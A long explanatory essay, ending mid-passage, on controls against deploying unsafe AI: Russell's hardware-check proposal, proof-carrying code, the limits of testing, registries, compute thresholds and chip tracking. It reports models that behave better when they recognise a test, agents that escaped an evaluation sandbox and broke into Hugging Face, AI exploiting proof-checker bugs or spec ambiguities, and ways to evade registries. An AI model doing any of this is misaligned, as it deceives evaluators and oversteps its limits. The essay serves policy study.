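# Preventing the deployment of unsafe or uncertified AI systems: registries, licences, liability, enforcement and hardware controls

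## Why safe designs do not stop unsafe systems

Controls on AI deployment are the laws, institutions and technical devices meant to keep people from using unsafe AI systems. Governments have enacted some of them, companies have adopted others voluntarily, and several are only proposals. Most AI safety research addresses a different problem, which is how to build a system that behaves well, and the most ambitious researchers want a mathematical proof that it will. Even if they succeed, their design will protect people only from the systems that follow it. Someone else may still build a system without it, perhaps because the safe design is slower or refuses to do what that person wants.

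### What deployment is

Deployment means putting an AI system to use, whether or not it is publicly launched. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own system, from external deployment to private customers or the public. External access ranges from a chat application to files that anyone can download. For control, it matters most who holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever has them can run the model and alter it.

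In an ordinary public release, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests and receive answers. This leaves many chances to intervene. Evaluators can test the model before launch. Afterwards, the developer can monitor how people use it, close accounts, change the safeguards for everyone at once or switch the model off. Switching it off does not undo what users have already done with its answers.

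Limited access works the same way with fewer users, though keeping the number down is hard. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 40 companies, so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that an unauthorised group had been using the model continuously since then, and Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through an outside vendor. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. The report concerned use of a running service, however, so Anthropic could in principle cut the group off.

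Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. Sharing platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the files down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined user will find another copy. The developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. The last dependable point of control is therefore before publication. Publication also has large benefits, because researchers with small budgets can study and adapt the model, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines.

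*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. This is the easiest form of deployment to reverse, because the company can stop whenever it likes, but it is also the hardest to see, and outsiders may not know it is happening. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes companies using their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release, sometimes with weaker safety filters or wider access than the public version has. A rule that takes effect at release does not cover this period.

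Whether a law on "deployment" covers internal use depends on how it is written. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most capable models, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law covers internal use through separate duties. For example, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. But Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that most of them leave room to read "deploy" as more than public or commercial release.

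### Russell's argument about bad actors

In July 2023 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the gap between safe designs and unsafe users. Russell's written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), starts from the way governments regulate aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. The provider has to show that the product meets stated safety criteria before selling it, and Russell accepts that a provider who can't show this can't sell the product.

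Russell conceded that nobody had adequate criteria for applying this principle to AI. No one knew how to write a test that would exclude only the systems that threaten human existence, or how to specify a standard design whose safety is reasonably guaranteed, as regulators can for a nuclear plant. He expected research to close the gap eventually, and one line of work he listed was formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct. Once some form of AI was provably safe and beneficial, governments could make it mandatory.

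A mandate for safe designs only constrains people who comply with it. Russell added that none of the research he had listed deals with bad actors who deliberately deploy capable but unsafe systems for their own ends, and that freely available AI software makes such actors more likely. Software is easy to copy, and he did not think governments could stop these actors by controlling it, since policing its spread "seems to be essentially impossible".

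Governments can regulate the production of advanced chips even where they can't control software files, because very few companies make the chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Russell suggested requiring computer hardware to check each piece of software before running it and to reject any that lacks the required safety properties. At first the hardware could check for a cryptographic signature from an authorised producer, as many web browsers already do. Later, under an approach called proof-carrying code, the software could come with a proof of its own safety for the hardware to verify, so no licensing authority would have to vouch for it.

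Russell summed this up as a change from type A machines, which run any program not known to be malicious, including ones nobody has examined, to type B machines, which run only programs known to be safe. An attacker can get past a type A machine with a new malicious program, but getting past type B requires forging a signature, finding a hole in the safety criterion, or finding a different machine. Type B machines also block harmless programs that lack a proof of safety, so at first they would block nearly all existing software. Russell called the switch a "huge lift" for governments, industry and users, and thought software vendors could speed it up by releasing new versions that run only on type B machines. *Provably safe systems* (2023) contains a similar proposal for data centres, whose chips would execute only AI programs with a safety certificate.

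Russell's point that a safe design does not restrain people who decline to use it seems stronger than his remedy, because it needs no technical assumptions, while the chip proposal needs several. The version with proofs requires the criterion that he said nobody could yet write. The version with signatures does not need that criterion, but somebody must decide which producers to authorise, which is the licensing that the proofs were supposed to make unnecessary. Machines already sold would stay type A unless their owners replaced or modified them. The proposal also works only as long as dangerous AI needs chips from those few factories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a trend in the opposite direction, as cheaper training methods and techniques for spreading the work over many sites have made many AI projects less dependent on large central computing facilities.

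Russell made the demand more specific in a second submission to the Senate that December, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023). He wrote that "safe" was too vague a requirement, but that regulators could at least demand proof that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as replicating itself or breaking into other computers. Any system that did would have to come off the market. For an open-source system, that would mean removing every copy, so Russell concluded that copies would have to register themselves and contain code that lets a regulator shut them down. Anyone able to alter the software could presumably delete that code, which is a reason to put the control in the chip.

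### Acting before deployment and acting after harm

The available controls fall roughly into two groups. Some act before deployment by making use conditional on something such as a test result, a permission or a signature. Others respond after harm or a breach has occurred.

A certificate is a checkable statement that a system meets a stated requirement, backed by a proof, tests or an authority's signature. A registry is an official record of models, developers, chips or users, and does not by itself permit or forbid anything. A licence is a permission that a developer must obtain before acting and that the authority can refuse or withdraw. In pre-release review, government or outside evaluators examine a model before launch, with or without the power to stop it. Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it. Enforcement covers the inspections, fines and forced withdrawals that make the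 other rules effective. A hardware check is a test, built into a chip, that a program must pass for the chip to start or continue running it.

Licences, reviews and hardware checks mostly act before deployment. Liability and withdrawal act afterwards, although a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care beforehand. Certificates and registries are used at both stages. Whether a check comes in time also depends on the form of deployment. A review before public release is too late for a model that the developer's own staff already use. Some proposals therefore start earlier. AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026) summarises a June 2026 Guardian column in which Russell wanted licensing with minimum standards to apply before companies build frontier systems (those at or near the highest capability of their time), as well as before they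 release them.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 quotes a starker warning that waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leap suddenly.

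Rising capability makes delay more harmful. The damage done before a response is, very roughly, the harm a system does per day multiplied by the number of days it takes to stop it. The response time depends on how quickly people notice, investigate and give orders, and there is little reason to expect it to shrink as fast as the daily harm grows. If the system's weights have been published, that time may have no upper limit. SB 53, in AGORA's text, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is reasonable for a faulty product but long for software that can break into computers on its own, especially if it can also copy itself or hide what it is doing.

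Early rules are not always good ones, because regulators learn what to test for partly by watching weaker systems fail. The argument for acting early is strongest when a step is irreversible, and weaker for a service that a company can quickly switch off.

### Five test cases

How much a mechanism can do depends on who has the model and where. Five situations bring out the differences.

1. A law-abiding company is about to release a model that fails its tests. This is the easiest case, because the developer is known, the model is still on its servers and the evidence exists. What remains open is whether anyone outside the company can refuse. Under SB 53, in AGORA's text, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results no later than the release, but the company's own safety framework determines what follows from a bad result. Even here the tests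 may flatter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

2. A company runs a dangerous model only internally. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems; one of the models involved, according to OpenAI (2026), was a research prototype never intended for public release, so a rule triggered by release would not have touched it. Staff had looked into an alert on 27 June and decided that the evaluation could continue, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. A regulator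 would have had even less to go on. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that the EU's code of practice asks how developers use a model in their own work without specifying which facts about internal deployment they must disclose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists as a research goal the infrastructure that would make outside authorities aware of such deployments.

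3. The weights are already out, because the developer published them or a thief took them. Punishing the developer may deter the next one, but it does not bring the model back. Theft is probably the worse variant, since closed models are on average more capable than open ones and a thief has no reputation or business to protect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

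4. The developer is in a country without the rule. An inspector's authority ends at the border and a download does not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats misuse of published weights as a shared international interest for this reason. Russell was hopeful about a treaty, on the grounds that every state wants AI to stay under human control and that states have managed to agree on nuclear safety and on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A shared interest is some way short of an agreement, and a developer may be at work in the meantime.

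5. A capable small model needs only ordinary hardware. It can slip under any rule that relies on large amounts of computing power or on specialised chips. SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and the legislature's own findings, in AGORA's text, concede that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. One route to such models is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation does need a stronger model to learn from, so dangerous abilities that spread by this route should appear first in large models, whose developers are few and easy to find. How much warning that gives is uncertain. For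 open-weight models of all sizes, the same experts put the lag behind the leading closed models at less than a year.

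## What a certificate of safety can establish

Russell's type B machine would run only programs known to be safe, but this requirement does not specify what counts as knowing. A certificate can be based on a proof, test results or an authority's signature, and these support quite different conclusions.

A mathematical proof shows that a precisely stated property holds in every case that a precise description of the system allows. Readers can check the proof themselves, so they do not need to trust whoever wrote it. However, the proof applies only to the system as described. If someone changes a line of the program or runs it on a computer with faulty memory, the guarantee no longer holds.

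Test results support only the claim that failures are rare in conditions like the ones tested. An argument has to connect the tests to real use. Engineers call the evidence and the argument together a safety case.

To sign a program cryptographically, an authority uses a secret key to compute a string of digits from the program's file. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the authority approved this exact file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature carries no information about how the program behaves. Its value as evidence of safety depends on what the authority did before signing, which may have been checking a proof, reading a safety case or just accepting a payment. Once somebody steals the key, the signature is no longer evidence even of approval. Licensed outside evaluators and chips that refuse unsigned software both depend on certificates of this sort.

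### What a clean test record shows

If a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. If p is the chance that a model fails on any one use, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

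That result would be excellent for many products, but at a billion uses a day it is compatible with up to 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three billion clean tests, each with a reliable way to judge whether the answer was a failure. Even that bound would be too high where a single failure could be a disaster.

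Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. "Probably" is fairly weak, since a car with exactly that rate would complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time, and the 95% upper bound is three failures per million miles. They add that the inference holds only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars as they get used to them, and the earlier record would then be weak evidence about the car's risk.

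The arithmetic also depends on tests resembling use, which there are two reasons to doubt for AI models. First, attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Second, a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, in which case more tests of the same kind add almost no evidence of safety.

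Engineers can learn more from tests if they understand how a system fails. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in a million. But the misses are no longer independent if an attacker finds a prompt that fools both. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to illustrate the broader value of understanding how systems fail. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

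### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want a comparable theory for AI. They use the term Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of approaches that give a system a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes, in a form that others can audit, that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

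As a toy example, a controller fills an empty water tank 10 metres deep. The world model has three assumptions: the pump raises the level by at most 0.1 metres a second, the depth gauge is wrong by at most 0.2 metres, and the valve closes within 5 seconds of an order. The specification is that the level never passes 10 metres. The controller orders the valve shut as soon as the gauge reads 9 metres. The true level is then at most 9.2 metres, and at most another 0.5 metres can flow in before the valve closes, so the level never passes 9.7 metres. This proof covers every sequence of events the assumptions allow, which no number of trial fillings could do. But if rust slows the valve to 12 seconds, the upper bound rises to 10.4 metres and the tank can overflow, even though the proof contains no mistake.

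Dalrymple and colleagues do not require an absolute guarantee. They also accept a proven upper limit on the probability that the system will break the specification. If nobody can find a proof, they accept an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. Their definition is still demanding. The specification should encode how much risk society will tolerate, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification and, where uncertain, allow for too many outcomes rather than too few.

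### How proof-carrying code works

Programmers had a working version of this idea, for a much smaller world, in 1996. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, started from a practical problem. The kernel of an operating system, the core part that controls the machine, sometimes has to run code from strangers, and monitoring that code as it runs slows it down. Their method moves the work to the stranger:

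1. The code consumer, here the kernel, publishes a safety policy. For a program that filters network traffic, the policy might be that it reads only the incoming data and writes only to a small area of memory reserved for it.
2. The code producer compiles the program into machine code and constructs a formal proof that this code obeys the policy.
3. The producer sends the code and the proof together in one file.
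4. The consumer's computer derives a logical formula from the code. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The computer then checks that the proof really does prove this formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the code runs at full speed with no further monitoring. If it fails, the code does not run.

Tampering with the code does not defeat step 4. Changing the code also changes the formula, so the old proof either fails or, if the change was harmless, is still valid. The consumer needs no cryptography or trusted outsider, as Necula and Lee emphasise, and doesn't have to know who wrote the program.

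Russell's proposal keeps this mechanism but replaces the policy about memory with one about dangerous behaviour. *Provably safe systems* would extend the mechanism to drones, robots and factories through "provable contracts", rules that are checked by secure hardware before a physical action. In each version, the consumer's main difficulty is step 1 and the producer's is step 2.

### Why proofs are hard to find and cheap to check

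A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of length 100, and each symbol added to the string multiplies that number by 50. Finding a proof requires searching these strings for a valid one, using any insight that narrows the search, while checking a proof requires only reading one string once and confirming each step.

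A proof checker can be very short. Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, has over a dozen verifiers. They make no inferences of their own and only confirm that a proof is correct as written. *Provably safe systems* describes one that takes 300 lines of Python, while the documentation of Eqthy, a smaller proof language, gives a length of about 630 lines for a Python checker for Metamath. A careful programmer could read either in full.

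A much larger demonstration came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, without anyone having read all 17 million lines, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one checker accepted the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and that another took about 28 minutes on 80.

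Proofs have also become much faster to produce. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, compares two formal proofs of known theorems. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Line counts are a poor measure of effort because AI proofs tend to be bloated; the company Math Inc. later cut one of its own from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. The speedup is still very large, and it matters for safety because in 2023 *Provably safe systems* identified generating code that meets a specification, and proving that it does, as the really hard steps. AI can now do both, but writing the specification, which the paper proposed leaving to humans with AI's help, has not become faster in the same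 way.

Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) traces this to a missing check in Lean's kernel, the component that has to approve every proof. The false proof also passed an independent checker because of a separate bug, which that checker's developers had fixed a week earlier. Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the problem.

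Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, though Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless somebody asked it to. The remedy was a checker that had itself been proved sound. Anthropic's model Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the checker executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Users still have to trust the compiler, the supporting software and the consistency of set theory. A second version in another programming language makes it unlikely that one compiler bug could make both accept an invalid proof. This is ample assurance for mathematicians, but someone determined to run a forbidden program has a stronger motive to look for remaining flaws, and a checker inside a chip may be harder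 to repair than one on a website.

### Specifying harm

The Riemann hypothesis was easy to state formally, because a two-line statement that experts had vetted was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Getting the statement right is often much harder. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly safe, since nobody can prove a false statement, but a true and provable statement that is weaker than intended would be worse.

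Something similar happens with formal proofs in mathematics. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups.

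Harm has no agreed definition, unlike a mathematical object such as a finite simple group. Dalrymple and colleagues point to theoretical proposals for defining harm and causation formally, but concede that neither is easy to formalise in general. They suggest writing definitions for particular contexts or using several specifications at once. Some other properties are straightforward to specify, and *Provably safe systems* gives the example that nobody should gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

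It is much easier to specify that a program cannot be attacked than that it cannot attack anything else. Proving that it resists attack requires describing the program and allowing for every possible input, but proving that it is harmless to others requires describing everything it might reach. That description would have to include, for example, an undiscovered flaw in someone else's database server that a series of ordinary-looking requests would trigger. A ban on all network access would be easy to specify and prove, but it would remove most of the program's usefulness. Russell's suggested minimum requirement, that a system must not break into other computers, sounds precise but is difficult to specify because it concerns what the system can do to others.

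Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. They also show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof it accompanies. For a safety certificate, such a mismatch matters little as long as the formal proof establishes the right property. But legal requirements start as ordinary language, and no algorithm can guarantee in general that a formal version means the same thing. People have to judge whether it does, as they do when interpreting statutes, and an AI system could exploit any ambiguity to pass.

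### Modelling the physical world

A proof that a system won't harm people's bodies needs a world model that includes those bodies. *Provably safe systems* describes DNA synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety. Such a proof would require a model of what an unfamiliar sequence can do inside a person. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, compared these demands to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists don't know what much of human RNA does.

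The figure is rhetorical, and AI may shorten the time considerably. But making proofs easier to produce will not be enough on its own, because biology lacks measurements as well as deductions. In 2024, scientists at Google and elsewhere mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

Defenders of formal methods reply that a proof doesn't need a complete simulation. One can prove from the conservation of energy, without calculating a pendulum's path, that it will never swing higher than its starting point if nobody pushes it. A world model can also be deliberately pessimistic. If it allows for everything that can really happen, and more, a proof that holds in the model also holds in the real world.

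This reply works well for tanks, bridges and aircraft controls, where engineers have had reliable models for decades. It is less convincing for DNA, because a pessimistic model would have to class many unfamiliar sequences as possibly lethal. A machine with a sound certificate would therefore block much legitimate research, and it would block more where biologists know less.

A proof that a program respects its memory policy normally assumes that the hardware changes a memory cell only when an instruction writes to it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program violates this assumption by accessing certain cells over and over until neighbouring cells change their contents. Somebody also has to check that the machine in use is the one the proof describes, which a person talking to a chatbot over the internet cannot tell from the proof alone. Checking this requires physical inspection or attestation,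 which is a signed report from the chip on what it is running.

### Proofs about neural networks

Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, and most of the properties researchers have proved about neural networks are narrow. A typical one is local robustness, which means that every input within a small distance ε of a given input x gets the same classification as x. For example, if a network recognises a photograph of a stop sign and is locally robust at that photograph, slight changes to the pixels cannot make it classify the sign as a speed limit sign.

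One way to prove this is to feed ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers, and check that every output in the resulting range gives the correct decision. The computed range includes every possible output, but it is often wider than necessary. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a method that treats the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. Over many layers, this error can grow until the range is too wide to prove anything. Methods that give tighter ranges need more computation.

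Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an anonymous online overview, gives about a million neurons as the limit of formal verification in specialised cases. The source is weak, and better AI provers may raise the limit. Size is probably a smaller obstacle than specifying what to prove. Local robustness can be stated in one line of mathematics, but nobody has a comparable formula for "does not help anyone build a weapon", so even a faster verifier could not check for it.

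Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems*, largely agree that language models are too messy for this kind of proof. They expect that powerful proof-carrying programs will generally not be neural networks. Instead, neural networks would discover the algorithms and knowledge, and AI would turn these into ordinary code with a proof. *Provably Safe AI*, another talk published by FAR.AI, describes a process in which a human writes the specification, an AI writes the program and the proof, and a small checker validates the result.

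The verified Lean checker closely fits that description, so the method already works for a demanding program with a clear specification. Companies use related methods in commercial software. Amazon's cloud division has an executable Lean model of Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers prove security properties of the model and then, according to the Lean project's website, test the model against the production code. Part of the assurance about the running service therefore comes from tests.

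A general-purpose assistant has no clear specification to verify it against. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified tools but argues that they cannot replace work on the safety of generally capable AI, partly because a developer restricted to such tools would be uncompetitive. This seems right for now, and a law requiring proof of safety would effectively ban nearly everything AI developers now sell.

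One compromise is to check each action a network proposes instead of proving the network itself safe. A network might recommend a setting for a power plant, together with a proof that the setting keeps temperatures within limits. A simple controller would check the proof and apply the setting only if the proof was valid. Nobody would have to trust the network, because no proof of a false claim can pass a sound checker, even if the network is deceptive. This protection covers only actions that pass through the controller. A chatbot's advice, for example, goes to a person, who can act on it without any proof.

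### Certificates in the five test cases

A certificate doesn't stop anyone by itself, but a regulator or customer can demand one, and a chip can check for one. When a law-abiding company's model fails its tests, the certificate requirement has largely served its purpose, because one clear failure refutes a claim of safety that even 10,000 passes could not establish. A model in internal use could go through the same tests, but it has no customers to ask for the results.

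Certification is harder to apply to models with published weights, because a certificate covers only one exact version. Once a user retrains the model, its file no longer matches the signature, the old test results apply to a different system, and any proof has to be redone. The altered model will still run on an ordinary computer without a valid certificate. So will a small model that someone trains at home, even if its size makes it easier to verify.

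When the developer is abroad, proofs have one advantage over signatures, which require the regulator to trust the foreign authority that issued them. The regulator can recheck a proof without trusting the developer or its government, provided that both sides accept the specification and can confirm which system is running.

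## Registries of models, developers and chips

Before regulators can check a system's certificate, they have to know that the system exists and who is responsible for it. A registry records these facts but doesn't give officials the power to reject a system. A registrar has to register even a dangerous model if the developer's paperwork is complete, while a licensing authority can refuse to license it.

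A registry restrains people when other activities require registration. In most countries it is an offence to drive an unregistered car, and police can use the number plate to trace the owner, though registration does not make the car safe. A law could similarly forbid businesses to sell, host, insure or use an unregistered AI model. If officials could also remove a model from the registry for being unsafe, the registry would in effect be a licensing system.

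The proposals cover six kinds of record, each with its own weak point.

| Record of | What an entry could hold | What could depend on it | How to stay off it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Developer, size, training method, test results | Sale, hosting, business use | Keep the model secret, or alter a published one |
| Developers | Owners, address, responsible officer | Right to operate, insurance | Work abroad or behind a shell company |
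| Large training runs | Amount of computation, dates, data centre | Access to more computing power | Split the run among several providers |
| AI agents | Responsible company, underlying model, certificates | Access to websites and payments | Pose as a human user |
| Chips | Serial number, owner, location | Resale, repair, software updates | Smuggle the chip |
| Cloud customers | Identity, ownership, amount rented | Continued service | Use a front company or many accounts |

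Chips are easier to check than models or developers because an inspector can go to a building and count them, which nobody can do with the copies of a model.

### Proposals for models and agents

In July 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a government register of the largest models in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Developers would have to give the government basic information about them. They presented the register as a foundation for later rules, since officials can hardly regulate models they do not know about.

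McKernon, Glasser and colleagues worked out a fuller design in *AI Model Registries* (2024). Each entry would cover the model's architecture and size and the computing power and data used to train it. They also considered which safety evaluations to include. They would enforce registration mainly by barring third parties from using unregistered models, with fines as a secondary measure. This seems the right order, because business customers are easy to find and have little reason to break the law for a supplier, and a developer who loses them loses revenue at once. But the ban would not constrain a company that keeps its model for itself, or a criminal.

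A model registry also depends on what developers report. An official can confirm that a file is the registered one by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short strings of digits computed from the whole file. But a retrained model no longer matches its registered fingerprint or its signature, and its file may not reliably show where it came from.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or sending email on their own, raise a different problem, because one model can run as thousands of agents for thousands of people. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving each running instance its own identifier, as each Boeing 747 has. The identifier would link to a record of the system's safety certificates and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They thought identifiers would be most worthwhile for agents that make payments or contact people.

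A bank's website might request a visiting agent's identifier, check a cryptographic signature from the company running it, look up the record and then decide what the agent may do. A dishonest company would leave out the identifier and have its agent pose as a person. How well identifiers work therefore depends on whether websites block agents without one and whether they can tell software from people.

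### Registration duties in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act contains the nearest thing to a legal register of frontier models. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or after they learn that it will. The Commission must publish a list of these models. These developers must also meet obligations such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but they do not have to wait for approval.

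The same Act provides for a public database of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The category is based on a system's use rather than its size. Providers have to register these systems before selling them. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish documents and send summaries to a state office, which gives officials much of what a register would hold without creating one. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, goes a step further and has large developers file a statement of who owns them with an office in the state's financial regulator. (China's filing system looks like registration but works as approval before release.)

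### Compute thresholds

Legislators usually set a minimum size for the models a law covers, measured by the number of operations in training, so that it doesn't apply to student projects. For a typical language model, this number is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The factor of 6 is the number of operations per weight for each token: about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 in SB 53.

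*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators like this measure. Large training runs use so much power that they are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply the chips, and operations, unlike danger, can be counted.

A fixed threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. First, a threshold that once covered only the largest models soon covers ordinary ones, because developers keep using more computation. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, which amounts to tenfold growth in 20 months. Second, the threshold can miss capable models, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. If the requirement halved every year, an ability that once took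 10^26 operations would take fewer than 10^25 within three and a half years, and models with that ability could fall below both thresholds. Some researchers have urged the EU to raise its threshold, which would solve the first problem but make the second worse.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should regularly revise the threshold using broad tests of ability, lowering it when a model matches earlier ones with less computation. The EU can already change its threshold without passing a new law. The proposal is sensible, but it depends on tests that are still imprecise, and a panel can only react to efficiency gains it hears about.

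The figures also come from the developers. According to Ansari, neither the EU nor the United States nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to verify them. Electricity use offers a rough check, but it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. Programs that classify a data centre's work from its power use and network traffic have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. But the customers in that research were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who are.

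### How to check where a chip is

Most frontier AI runs on specialised chips called GPUs, and Nvidia is their leading designer. The United States restricts exports of the best of these chips to China and some other countries. Smugglers evade the restrictions, often by selling first to a shell company in a country where the sale is legal. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

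The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces these controls, has few staff to track the chips after export. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some risky shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker is useful only until someone finds it, so attention has turned to the chips themselves.

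Ping-based location verification uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

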